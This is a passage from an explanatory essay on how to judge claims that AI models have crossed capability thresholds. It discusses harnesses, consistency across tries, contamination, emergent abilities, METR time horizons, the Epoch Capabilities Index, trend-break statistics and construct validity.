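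But giving every model the same interface handicaps some more than others. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, and a model trained to rely on written notes would lose less without that reasoning. The human participants remembered their thoughts between moves, so a comparison with people seems fairer if the model can too.

Tools also make results harder to interpret. In a harness called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run code, and in one maze game it wrote a program to find routes, then separate programs for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols. Because Astra wrote these tools, they are evidence of its ability in a way that Duke's hand-built harness is not. But the human participants had no computer to program, and ARC Prize treats the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

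Some harnesses raise accuracy mainly by spending more money. Chollet and colleagues found that a harness from the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31 to 54 percent, but also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. A claim that the system had passed 50 percent would be true, but a customer with a budget of a dollar per puzzle could not afford to run it with the harness.

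The right harness depends on the claim. The Standard harness suits a comparison of developers, while an employer deciding whether to hand over a job needs results from the product it would use. For a safety threshold such as OpenAI's "Critical" hacking level, testers should use the strongest harness that an attacker could plausibly build, because an attacker has no reason to stick to a minimal one. It is harder to choose a harness for a claim of general intelligence. One reasonable rule would be to count software that stays the same for every task as part of the system, and to exclude anything that people wrote for the particular test. Astra's 99.9 percent score would still count under that rule, though ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI even with that score.

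### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A model can also answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters on questions that people find easy. The exam has 544 questions in families of four close variants. In one question, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

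The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on one try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, their average fell to 86 percent. Much of this drop occurs because small error rates add up quickly, as they do in any job with many steps. A model that is right 97 percent of the time gets four independent questions all right with probability $0.97^4$, or about 89 percent.

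These figures don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues chose questions partly because a wrong answer from a leading model would be surprising, and Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invites the public to submit more questions that models still get wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, so a version without pictures would probably make the same models look much more reliable.

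A system's average score on a single try does not determine how often it succeeds on every try. For example, three systems could each attempt 100 tasks five times and average 90 percent on a single try, yet differ in how many tasks they complete on all five tries.

| System | One try | All five tries | At least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: has a 90 percent chance on every task | 90% | 59% | almost 100% |
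| B: always solves 90 tasks and never solves the other 10 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| C: always solves 50 tasks and has an 80 percent chance on each of the rest | 90% | 66% | almost 100% |

If the threshold is success on all five tries for 80 percent of tasks, only B passes. If it is success on at least one of five tries for 95 percent of tasks, A and C pass and B fails. When tries at the same task are independent, a system with an average single-try score of $p$ will succeed on all five tries for between $p^5$ and $p$ of the tasks.

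The same formula works in reverse. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was right on all five attempts for 62.5 percent of the questions in AA-AnalystAgent, a test of finding figures in spreadsheets and reports. Its average score on a single try could be anything from 62.5 to about 91 percent, so another model that scored 75 percent on one try might be better or worse than Astra.

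The choice between these measures should depend on how easily someone can recognise a failure. A mathematician with a proof checker can let a model try five times and keep the one proof that works, so one success is enough. A hospital that uses a model to work out doses has no such checker, so it would want the model to be right every time.

### Contamination and private test sets

Contamination means that a model was trained on the test tasks or similar ones. This can raise its score without improving the ability the test is supposed to measure. Keeping the tasks secret prevents the simplest form, in which a model memorises the answers. ARC-AGI-1 and 2 both had secret puzzles, but these closely resembled the published ones, so a developer could use a model to invent similar puzzles and solve them, check the solutions and train on the results, repeating this millions of times.

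Chollet and colleagues believe that something like this has happened, by accident or on purpose. The grids reach a model as numbers, and the foundation's prompt for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think did not mention ARC-AGI or explain which number stood for which colour. The model's reasoning still used the correct colours, green for 3 and magenta for 6. This is good evidence that Gemini's training included a lot of ARC-AGI data, but Chollet and colleagues say they can't measure how much that helped.

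For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation published only 25 games and made the 110 secret ones harder and deliberately different. It uses 55 of the secret games, called "semi-private", to test commercial models over the internet. The developers' servers receive these games, so some could leak. The foundation reserves the other 55 for its competition.

Scores on the public games can be almost meaningless as evidence of generality. The foundation released a program that scores 100 percent on them by replaying human moves. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which lists results from outside developers, an agent called Tycho also scores 100 percent on the public games. Tycho may be impressive, but we can't tell from that score how it would do on games its designers had never seen.

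OpenAI's experiment with Sol also used the public games. Sol's familiarity with those games could have inflated both of its scores, but is less likely to explain the difference between the scores, because Sol played the same games each time. The large gap between Astra's two scores on the semi-private games also suggests that the effect is real.

Keeping the test games secret prevents outsiders from repeating the test. *Schema* (2026), which presents an agent that learns the rules of unknown games, evaluates it on the public games because the foundation does not release the others for general academic use. Secrecy also doesn't stop a developer from training a model on thousands of home-made games in the same style, and only information about the training data could rule that out.

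### What a test report must state

Testers also have to decide what to do with unfinished tasks. The leaderboard for Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, left out nine of the 122 tasks for Claude Fable 5.2 because a fallback model had handled them, IBTimes UK reports. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* counts tasks without a full output as wrong. If a model averaged 60 percent on 113 tasks, counting nine more as failures would lower its score to 56 percent.

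Developers may also revise their figures. According to TNW, Fortune found that OpenAI changed five scores in its Astra announcement after publishing it. One of them, Sol's score on a hacking benchmark, rose from 5.5 to 11.5 percent because the new figure came from a reasoning setting that customers can't buy. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, which is enough to decide a close result.

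Before anyone can check a claim that a system has crossed a threshold, the report has to state:

- the exact version of the model, its reasoning effort, and whether customers can use that version and setting;
- the harness, including the prompt, the tools, what the model could remember between steps, and whether anyone had adapted the software to this test;
- the limits on actions, time and money, and what the run actually cost;
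- which tasks the testers used, how many there were, who had access to them beforehand, and whether the developer trained the model on similar ones;
- how many times the model tried each task, and whether the score counts one try, the best try or success on every try;
- how many settings or complete runs the testers tried before choosing the result they reported, and how much the results varied;
- how they treated unfinished tasks and tasks that another model completed;
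- who the human participants were, what tools they had, and whether the human figure includes people who gave up;
- the scoring formula and the pass mark, with the date on which the testers fixed them, and any later corrections to the score.

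## Telling a jump in ability from steady progress

Even a well-reported test does not show whether anything important changes at the pass mark. A capability threshold could mark an abrupt change, like water freezing at 0°C, or just a point in steady progress, like a growing child reaching 150 centimetres.

### Emergent abilities

Some of the best-known evidence for real jumps in ability came from experiments with larger and larger language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. For example, versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, scored close to zero on arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers until training used about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations, and then accuracy rose sharply.

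Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring had created most of these jumps. Arithmetic tests usually give credit only if the whole answer is right. If a model gets each of ten independent steps right with probability $p$, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$.

| Accuracy per step | Accuracy on the full answer |
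|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

Accuracy per step rises by 19 percentage points in this table, while accuracy on the full answer rises by 79. When accuracy per step is lower, improvements barely show in the full-answer score. A model that gets half its steps right completes about one answer in 1,000, so it would most likely score zero on a 100-question test. If the next model gets 90 percent of its steps right, it will seem to have gained the ability suddenly.

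Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, and the jumps became gradual improvements. They also found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under two measures, both of which give an answer full credit or none. Scoring image models in a similar way made them appear to gain abilities suddenly too. This is strong evidence that many reported jumps came from the scoring. Wei and colleagues had themselves noted that exact-match scoring can hide gradual improvement.

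### Breaks that remain under smoother scoring

Later work found some thresholds that all-or-nothing scoring can't fully explain. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models and compared them by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Models with the same loss did about equally well on other tests, whatever their size. On several exams, models stayed near chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. For the multiple-choice exams, the threshold remained even with scores that gave partial credit for assigning more probability to the right option. The 2.2 figure depends on the text and on how the software splits it into pieces, so it can't serve as a threshold for other developers' models.

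Researchers have also seen abrupt changes within a single training run. Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that small language models suddenly learn to continue repeated patterns early in training, and that the change is visible in the loss itself. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues studied a small model that learned a form of addition. It memorised its training examples and much later, quite abruptly, began to solve new ones. Inside the model, they found that the mechanism for solving them had formed gradually before its score on new examples rose.

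In 2025, Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small models of several sizes many times each, changing only the random starting values between runs of the same size. On some tasks, most models of a given size either learned a general method or failed to, and larger models succeeded more often. A single run can therefore show a real jump in ability even if the average over many runs rises smoothly. Developers usually train only one flagship model of a given size, so they may see a jump that would have appeared at a different size if they had trained the models again.

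All these breaks are in individual abilities, but a level such as Competent AGI covers many. If 200 abilities each appeared overnight but on different dates, the number of abilities a system had would still climb fairly steadily. A sudden change in general ability would require many of them to appear at about the same time.

### When a smooth gain changes what people do

A jump in full-answer accuracy can matter even if accuracy per step improves smoothly, because people often need the whole answer to be correct. One false step makes a proof invalid, and a bank transfer sent to the wrong account has failed even if every other detail was right.

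Suppose an employee needs 60 minutes to do a ten-step job and 10 minutes to check an AI's attempt at it. If the attempt fails, the employee does the whole job by hand. Trying the AI first takes $10 + 60(1 - P)$ minutes on average, where $P$ is the chance that the full answer is right. This saves time only if $P$ is above one-sixth, which requires a per-step accuracy of about 0.84. A sensible employee would therefore start using the AI when its per-step accuracy rises from 0.83 to 0.84.

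Usage could therefore jump even though the model barely changed. The time saved per job still grows smoothly with per-step accuracy, from about half a minute at 0.84 to 26 minutes at 0.95. The accuracy at which the AI becomes worth using also depends on the job. If checking took 30 minutes, that threshold would be about 0.93.

### METR's time horizon

To tell a jump from steady progress, testers need a continuous scale that covers several generations of models. METR, a research nonprofit, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts. The model may finish much faster than a person, and a two-hour horizon does not mean it can work alone for two hours.

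METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled contractors attempt the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. As Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it, the chance $p$ of completing a task that takes a person time $t$ satisfies

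$$\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A higher $\alpha$ means a more capable model, and $\beta$ is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. At 50 percent success the log-odds are zero, so the 50 percent horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. At 80 percent the odds are 4 to 1, which gives a horizon of

$$h_{80} = h_{50} \times 2^{-\ln 4/\beta}$$

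If $\beta$ is 0.6, a model with a 50 percent horizon of 10 hours has an 80 percent horizon of about 2 hours. The two figures come from the same two-parameter curve, so they are not independent measurements. METR (2026) warns that better results on very long tasks can lower a model's 80 percent horizon. This happens because those results flatten the whole fitted curve, including the part that covers shorter tasks.

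A 50 percent success rate on tasks of a given length is an average, and the chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists most of the 50 percent horizons below. The figure for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, comes from METR.

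| Model | Release | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

At 80 percent success, Mythos Preview's horizon was about 4 hours, according to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

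The measured speed of growth depends on the starting year and the tasks. When METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, it found doubling times of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The old suite gave 165 days for models since 2023. Changing the tasks lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5, which made progress look faster. METR also corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting in March, so these doubling times are approximate.

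Equal steps on METR's scale may not be equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 models and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans. They found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes, so a small improvement can take a model across that range. If difficulty rises only a fifth as fast there as elsewhere, the gain that takes one model from 2 to 30 minutes would take another from 1 hour to only about 1 hour 43 minutes. METR's chart would show a much larger jump for the first model, even though both improved equally.

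### When the tasks run out

To place a model on the scale, testers need some tasks that it usually fails. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's estimate for Mythos Preview as "at least" 16 hours, which was "at the upper end" of what METR could measure without new tasks. In May, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the length of the other 26. As a rough illustration, suppose that all 31 take exactly eight hours and $\beta$ is again 0.6. A model with a 16-hour horizon would complete about 20 of them, and one with a 32-hour horizon about 24. But the luck of which tasks were in the suite would typically change the count by almost three, so a doubling of the horizon would be hard to distinguish from luck.

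METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. If a contract had set a threshold at 40 hours, a normal working week, METR could not have said whether Opus 4.6 had reached it. Anthropic's previous Opus model, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later, so it should have reached about six and a half hours at the long-run doubling time of 196 days. That is also inside the interval, so the result was consistent with both the old trend and a dramatic acceleration.

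Claims that an AI system has reached a new level usually concern the newest and strongest model, which is also the most likely to exhaust the existing tasks. This was already a problem in 2025, when the leading models' time horizons were between one and four hours. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the suite then had only 14 tasks in that range and their topics were public, so a laboratory could raise its model's horizon by training on similar work, perhaps unintentionally.

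METR has since added harder tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published results from a new set of evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. METR also added tasks that require judgement. Its staff found none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

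Longer tasks let a test measure higher levels of ability, but calibrating them takes a lot of human time. METR has typically had about four people attempt each task. If a task takes 200 hours, four attempts need 800 hours, or 20 working weeks, and some of those people may fail. Testers can instead estimate how long the task would take, but an estimate that is twice the true time can inflate the horizon by a similar factor.

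### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with ceilings by linking many benchmarks together. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes it, says that models typically max out a benchmark within one to three years. The index combined 41 benchmarks in one version, using an item-response model like those that examiners use to compare candidates who sat different papers. The model predicts the score of AI system $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

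$$S_{mb} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the system's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $a_b$ is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The statistical software estimates all three from the published scores. It can place an easy benchmark and a hard one on the same scale if some systems have taken both, or if a chain of other benchmarks links them through shared systems.

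Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and an $a_b$ of 0.1. Systems at 140, 150, 160 and 170 would score about 27, 50, 73 and 88 percent. The first two 10-point gains in capability each raise the score by 23 percentage points, but the last raises it by only 15 because the score is approaching 100 percent. The model allows for this flattening, so the index can still show steady progress.

The formula would fit equally well if the scale were stretched or shifted, so someone has to choose the units. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at medium reasoning effort, at 150. One unit is a twentieth of the gap between those two models. Zero has no special meaning on this scale, so a system at 160 is not twice as capable as one at 80. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.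 Claims of acceleration depend on this property, which follows largely from assuming that scores rise along a logistic curve.

The index can outlast any single benchmark, but it still needs some benchmarks that are difficult for the newest models. It also doesn't express capability in hours. Naam reports a rule of thumb that the 80 percent time horizon doubles with about every five ECI points, and some analysts have used index scores in this way to estimate horizons beyond the range of METR's tasks. Naam compared such estimates with data on work inside AI companies. Models completed 80 percent of tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for faulty tasks, and about nine minutes at Google. The horizons estimated from the index were 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap may arise because METR's contractors start each task with little context, while a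 company's own staff could do the same work faster. But the comparison is a good reason not to treat hours inferred from an index as measurements.

### Testing for a change of slope

A new level could show up in a trend as a sudden jump or as faster progress from then on. To distinguish them, analysts can fit one equation that allows for both:

$$y_i = a + b t_i + d J_i + c J_i (t_i - t_0) + e_i$$

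Here $y_i$ is the ECI score of model $i$, or the logarithm of its time horizon, and $t_i$ is its release date. $J_i$ is 0 for models released before the suspected break at $t_0$ and 1 for later ones, and $e_i$ is random error. The old slope is $b$, the size of any jump is $d$, and the change in slope is $c$. If the old trend continues, both $d$ and $c$ should be close to zero.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The calculation included three recent models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express quoted the estimate in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

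The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone could fit a single step up at Mythos with no change in the rate of progress, but that the unreleased internal models rule this out. It remains possible that there was both a jump and faster progress afterward. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum user redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also matched the data quite well.

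It takes time to tell a one-off jump from a change of slope. The new trend on METR's graph was about 29 points a year, which implies an old trend of about 15. Six months after the break, a change of slope would have put models 7 points above the old trend, and so would a one-off jump of 7 points. After a year, the gap would have been 14 points with the change of slope but still 7 with the jump.

The number of models and the period they cover both limit what the data can show. If the analysts fit a separate line after the break, the standard error of its slope is

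$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i - \bar{t})^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the typical scatter of models around the line and $\bar{t}$ is their average release date. Suppose the scatter is 3 points and five models appear at equal intervals over a year. The standard error is then 3.8 points a year, so an increase of 14 points a year stands out clearly. If the same five models appear within six months, the standard error doubles to 7.6, and the increase falls just short of the usual standard of about two standard errors. If the analysts also have to estimate the scatter from those five models, they need more than three.

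Five models may give less information than five independent measurements. Dprkay suspects that two of the unreleased models were versions of public ones, because their dates matched and their scores differed by less than 2 points. Measurement error also grows near a ceiling. Opus 4.6's interval of 5 to 66 hours spans almost four doublings, or about 16 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days.

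Looking for a break in the trend after seeing the data makes a false alarm more likely, because an analyst who tries every date will often find one where the slope seems to change. Some statistical tests correct for this search, but most need far more data points than AI trends provide. A better safeguard is to publish a forecast before the data come in. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50 percent horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. After seeing the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, she concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast had been much too conservative, though she cautioned against taking the estimate literally.

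Whether progress looks like a jump can also depend on whose models the trend tracks. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with other laboratories. If so, the best model from any laboratory would have improved less abruptly than Anthropic's own models. Outsiders can't settle this with the published data, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

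## Checking whether a pass shows general intelligence

A break in a trend can show that models are improving faster, but it can't show what they are getting better at. When a system passes a threshold for AGI, someone still has to establish that the pass means the system is generally intelligent. Testing specialists look for four main kinds of evidence, and a good driving test has all of them:

- Content: the tasks cover the ability. A test in an empty car park would leave out traffic.
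- Structure: scores on the parts of the test relate to each other as the theory of the ability predicts. If steering and braking both depend on general driving skill, people who are good at one should tend to be good at the other.
- Agreement: candidates who do well also do well on other tests of driving, but not necessarily on tests of something else, such as spelling.
- Prediction: people who pass go on to have fewer crashes.

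A test's predictions are hardest to check when the threshold is AGI. Researchers can check a driving test against crashes, which police and insurers record and can count without agreeing on what good driving is. For general intelligence, researchers can compare one test with another, but they have no agreed, independent list of which systems are generally intelligent.

Many benchmark designers offer little evidence that their benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They found that 53.4 percent of the papers gave some evidence of construct validity, though this could be as little as an argument that the design captured what users want. About 35 percent compared the benchmark with similar ones, 31 percent compared it with a more realistic setting, and 16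 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. Most papers defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers considered almost half of those definitions contested. These percentages are approximate, because pairs of reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately.

### Whether the tasks cover general intelligence

Content evidence for an AGI threshold would be a description of everything the level covers and a set of tasks that fairly sample it. The ten-domain score comes closer to this than most benchmarks because it takes its list of abilities from an existing theory. But that theory describes how people differ, so it may miss abilities that nearly everyone has and a machine may lack.

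Ordinary benchmarks are further from a fair sample. Fewer than 10 percent of those in the review used complete real-world tasks, and 27 percent included items chosen because they were easy to obtain. This can make scores misleading. For example, contestants in AIME, an American mathematics competition, aren't allowed to use calculators, so the problems involve convenient numbers, and a model's score may not predict how it would do with larger ones.

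The number of questions a test has on each subject can also be accidental. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) points out that the MMLU exam has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Nobody has argued that law is a better sign of general intelligence than chemistry, but a model that improves by 20 percentage points on law gains about 353 correct answers, more than it could get by answering every chemistry question correctly.

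### One failure and many passes

No finite list of passes can confirm a claim of AGI. Under the rule that Morris and colleagues suggest, though, a few ordinary tasks that people can do and the system can't are enough to refute it. The questions about steaming coffee mugs in Humanity's First Exam are tasks of this kind.

A failure can also mislead. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* warns that test takers may seem stupid only because the procedure is unfamiliar or they have trouble perceiving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the ARC-AGI-3 games partly because the harness discarded its reasoning. A single failure refutes a claim only after testers have ruled out causes like these.

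A system that passes most of Morris and colleagues' living benchmark might still fail some other test. They reply to this problem of confirmation that any undiscovered failures would eventually be so unusual as to be "practically irrelevant".

This reply works best if the testers draw tasks at random from the work that people actually give the system. If the system then passed all 500 of 500 tasks, they could say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate on that work is no more than about 0.6 percent. They can't calculate such a limit from 500 hand-picked tasks, because the system may fail on tasks that no designer thought of. Only 17.1 percent of the benchmarks in the review used random sampling.

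Unusual failures can also matter. A system that handles a million requests a day and fails on 0.6 percent of them fails 6,000 times a day, which may be tolerable for restaurant recommendations but not for drug doses. People make odd mistakes too, but they often make different ones, so a colleague can catch them. Copies of the same model are much more likely to share a weakness.

A rare failure can also become common once someone looks for it. KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go far better than any person. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, beat it in 14 of 15 games with a strategy that researchers had found by training another program to attack it. The strategy would fail against a decent human player, so it had rarely come up in KataGo's games. Until the researchers found it, most users could have ignored the weakness, which is consistent with Morris and colleagues' reply.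 The reply is much less convincing for a system that attackers will search for weaknesses.

### Whether one factor lies behind the scores

If general intelligence is a single ability behind many skills, scores on different tests should rise and fall together. People's scores do, and one factor typically accounts for about 40 to 60 percent of the variance, a measure of how much scores differ. Ilić and Gignac (2023) ran the same kind of analysis on 591 AI models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. Later analyses appear in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, by David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute.

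| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variance explained by the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| The same, after removing the trend over time | 19 | 5 | 77% |

These results don't necessarily show that models have more general intelligence than people do. Ilić and Gignac declined to call their factor artificial general intelligence (AGI), partly because their benchmarks were so similar. They would expect a true AGI to do well on spatial tests as well as verbal ones. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* likewise takes its 75 percent figure as a sign that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing.

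Finding a strong factor also doesn't show what causes it. Among children aged 4 to 16, vocabulary, running speed and shoe size all increase with age. One factor would explain most of the differences between the children, but that factor would be age rather than intelligence.

Release date may play a similar role for models. If $K$ tests all correlate with each other at $r$, the first factor explains a share of the variance equal to

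$$\frac{1 + (K-1)r}{K}$$

Krakauer found that release date explained between 47 and 72 percent of the variance in each benchmark. If it explained 60 percent of the variance in each of five otherwise unrelated benchmarks, the correlation $r$ between any two would be 0.6, and the first factor would explain 68 percent of the total variance. General improvement in models over time could therefore produce a stronger factor than the one found in people. But it can't explain the whole result, because the factor still explained 77 percent of the variance after Krakauer removed the trend over time.

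Model size may explain some of the rest. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in a large set of results from a public leaderboard appeared to be a proxy for the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities and those capabilities influence the scores. This model predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an existing method based on scaling laws. Size would produce a strong factor whether it made a model more intelligent in general or improved many separate skills at once.

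Krakauer also argues that models have become more specialised. On four benchmarks, the first factor explained 92 percent of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 percent among four later ones. This is very weak evidence, because with only four models the first factor would explain about 60 percent on average even if the benchmarks were unrelated. The later models also scored close to the maximum on some benchmarks, which leaves little variation to correlate.

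Another of Krakauer's results is mostly a product of the method. After he subtracted the first factor from the five-benchmark data, seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. He interprets this as specialisation that the general factor had hidden. But all five benchmarks contributed almost equally to that factor, so each model's five remaining scores must add up to roughly zero. When one is high, the others tend to be low, and this alone pushes the average correlation to about −0.25.

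### Whether a test measures the same thing in a machine

Even if models and people had identical factors, the same score could mean different things for each. Repeating seven digits backwards tests a person's working memory because they have to hold the digits in mind. A language model has the digits as text in its context window, so it can succeed for a different reason.

A test has measurement invariance if test takers with the same ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. For a score $X$, an ability $\xi$ and a group $g$, this means

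$$P(X \le x \mid \xi, g) = P(X \le x \mid \xi)$$

for every possible value of $x$, $\xi$ and $g$. Psychologists check this when they move a test from one population to another, such as when they translate it. Without it, a model at the 50th percentile of human scores may not have the ability of a median person.

One way to check is to compare how strongly each question reflects the ability in the two groups. A common model of the answer to question $i$ is

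$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i \xi + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\alpha_i$ is a constant, $\varepsilon_i$ is random error and $\lambda_i$, the loading, is the strength of the connection. When the scores and the trait are standardised, $\lambda_i^2$ is the share of the variance in the answers that the trait explains.

Sühr and colleagues did this for a personality test that people had already taken. One item, about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things, is meant to measure open-mindedness. Its loading was 0.60 among 470 people, so open-mindedness explained 36 percent of the variance in their answers. When they gave GPT-4 the test 100 times, the loading was 0.25, so open-mindedness explained only about 6 percent. A hundred runs of one model are not much like a hundred people, and Sühr and colleagues concede that treating runs as individuals is disputable. The result still shows that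 a test can produce a normal-looking score for a model without measuring what it measures in people.

Other research on questionnaires has found similar problems. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reports that the factors that describe human personality fit data from language models poorly, although tests designed for models have done better. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) shows that even an apparent match can be accidental. On one questionnaire, 10 of 37 models matched people no better than they would have with the items shuffled, even where the usual rule would count the match as identical.

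There is less evidence for tests of ability. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) summarises experiments in which models answered exam questions in place of students. The order of questions from easy to hard was often similar for models and students, but the similarity varied widely between subjects. If different questions are hard for models and people, a test's mix of questions can determine which of them looks more able.

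Invariance can fail even when all the test takers are models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared how difficult questions were in English and in other languages, after allowing for models' overall results. On average, difficulty differed for 48.3 percent of the questions tested in MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, and 31.8 percent of those in MMLU. For these questions, the chance of a correct answer shifted by roughly 38 percentage points. A pass mark validated in English might therefore mean something else in Swahili, where 69 percent of the MMLU questions were affected.

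### Whether different tests agree

If several good tests of general intelligence existed, a system that passed one should usually pass the others. In September, AGI Society compared GPT-6 Astra's results with tests and frameworks that researchers had proposed over many decades. For two of them, Turing's test and the Lovelace Test, it could list only evidence from earlier GPT models. In the Lovelace Test, a machine must create something that its designers can't explain. Nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some other abilities that researchers have proposed as signs of general intelligence.

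On more recent benchmarks, Astra's scores varied widely:

| Benchmark | Astra's score |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4, very hard mathematics | 97.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam, professional work | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, work through a computer's command line | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert-level questions, with tools | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% |

The benchmarks have no agreed pass mark for AGI, so none of these scores is a pass or a failure by itself. The Marcus–Brundage list does have a pass mark, which is eight tasks out of ten. According to AGI Society, its designers consider reaching that mark strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. But judges would have to assess Astra's work before anyone could count its successes.

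The gap between 97.6 and 41.4 percent could mean that Astra is better at mathematics than at automation, or only that AutomationBench has harder tasks. Results from many models would help distinguish these explanations. If models ranked in nearly the same order on both benchmarks, the benchmarks might be measuring the same ability at different levels of difficulty. Unrelated rankings would mean that they measure different abilities, a difference that a single verdict of "general" would hide. Krakauer found a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, though from a small number of models.

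Agreement between tests can also be weak evidence. If every model released before 2025 fails two tests and every later one passes both, the tests agree perfectly, but release date alone would predict the results just as well. Agreement would be more convincing if the tests also separated models of similar age and size in the same way.

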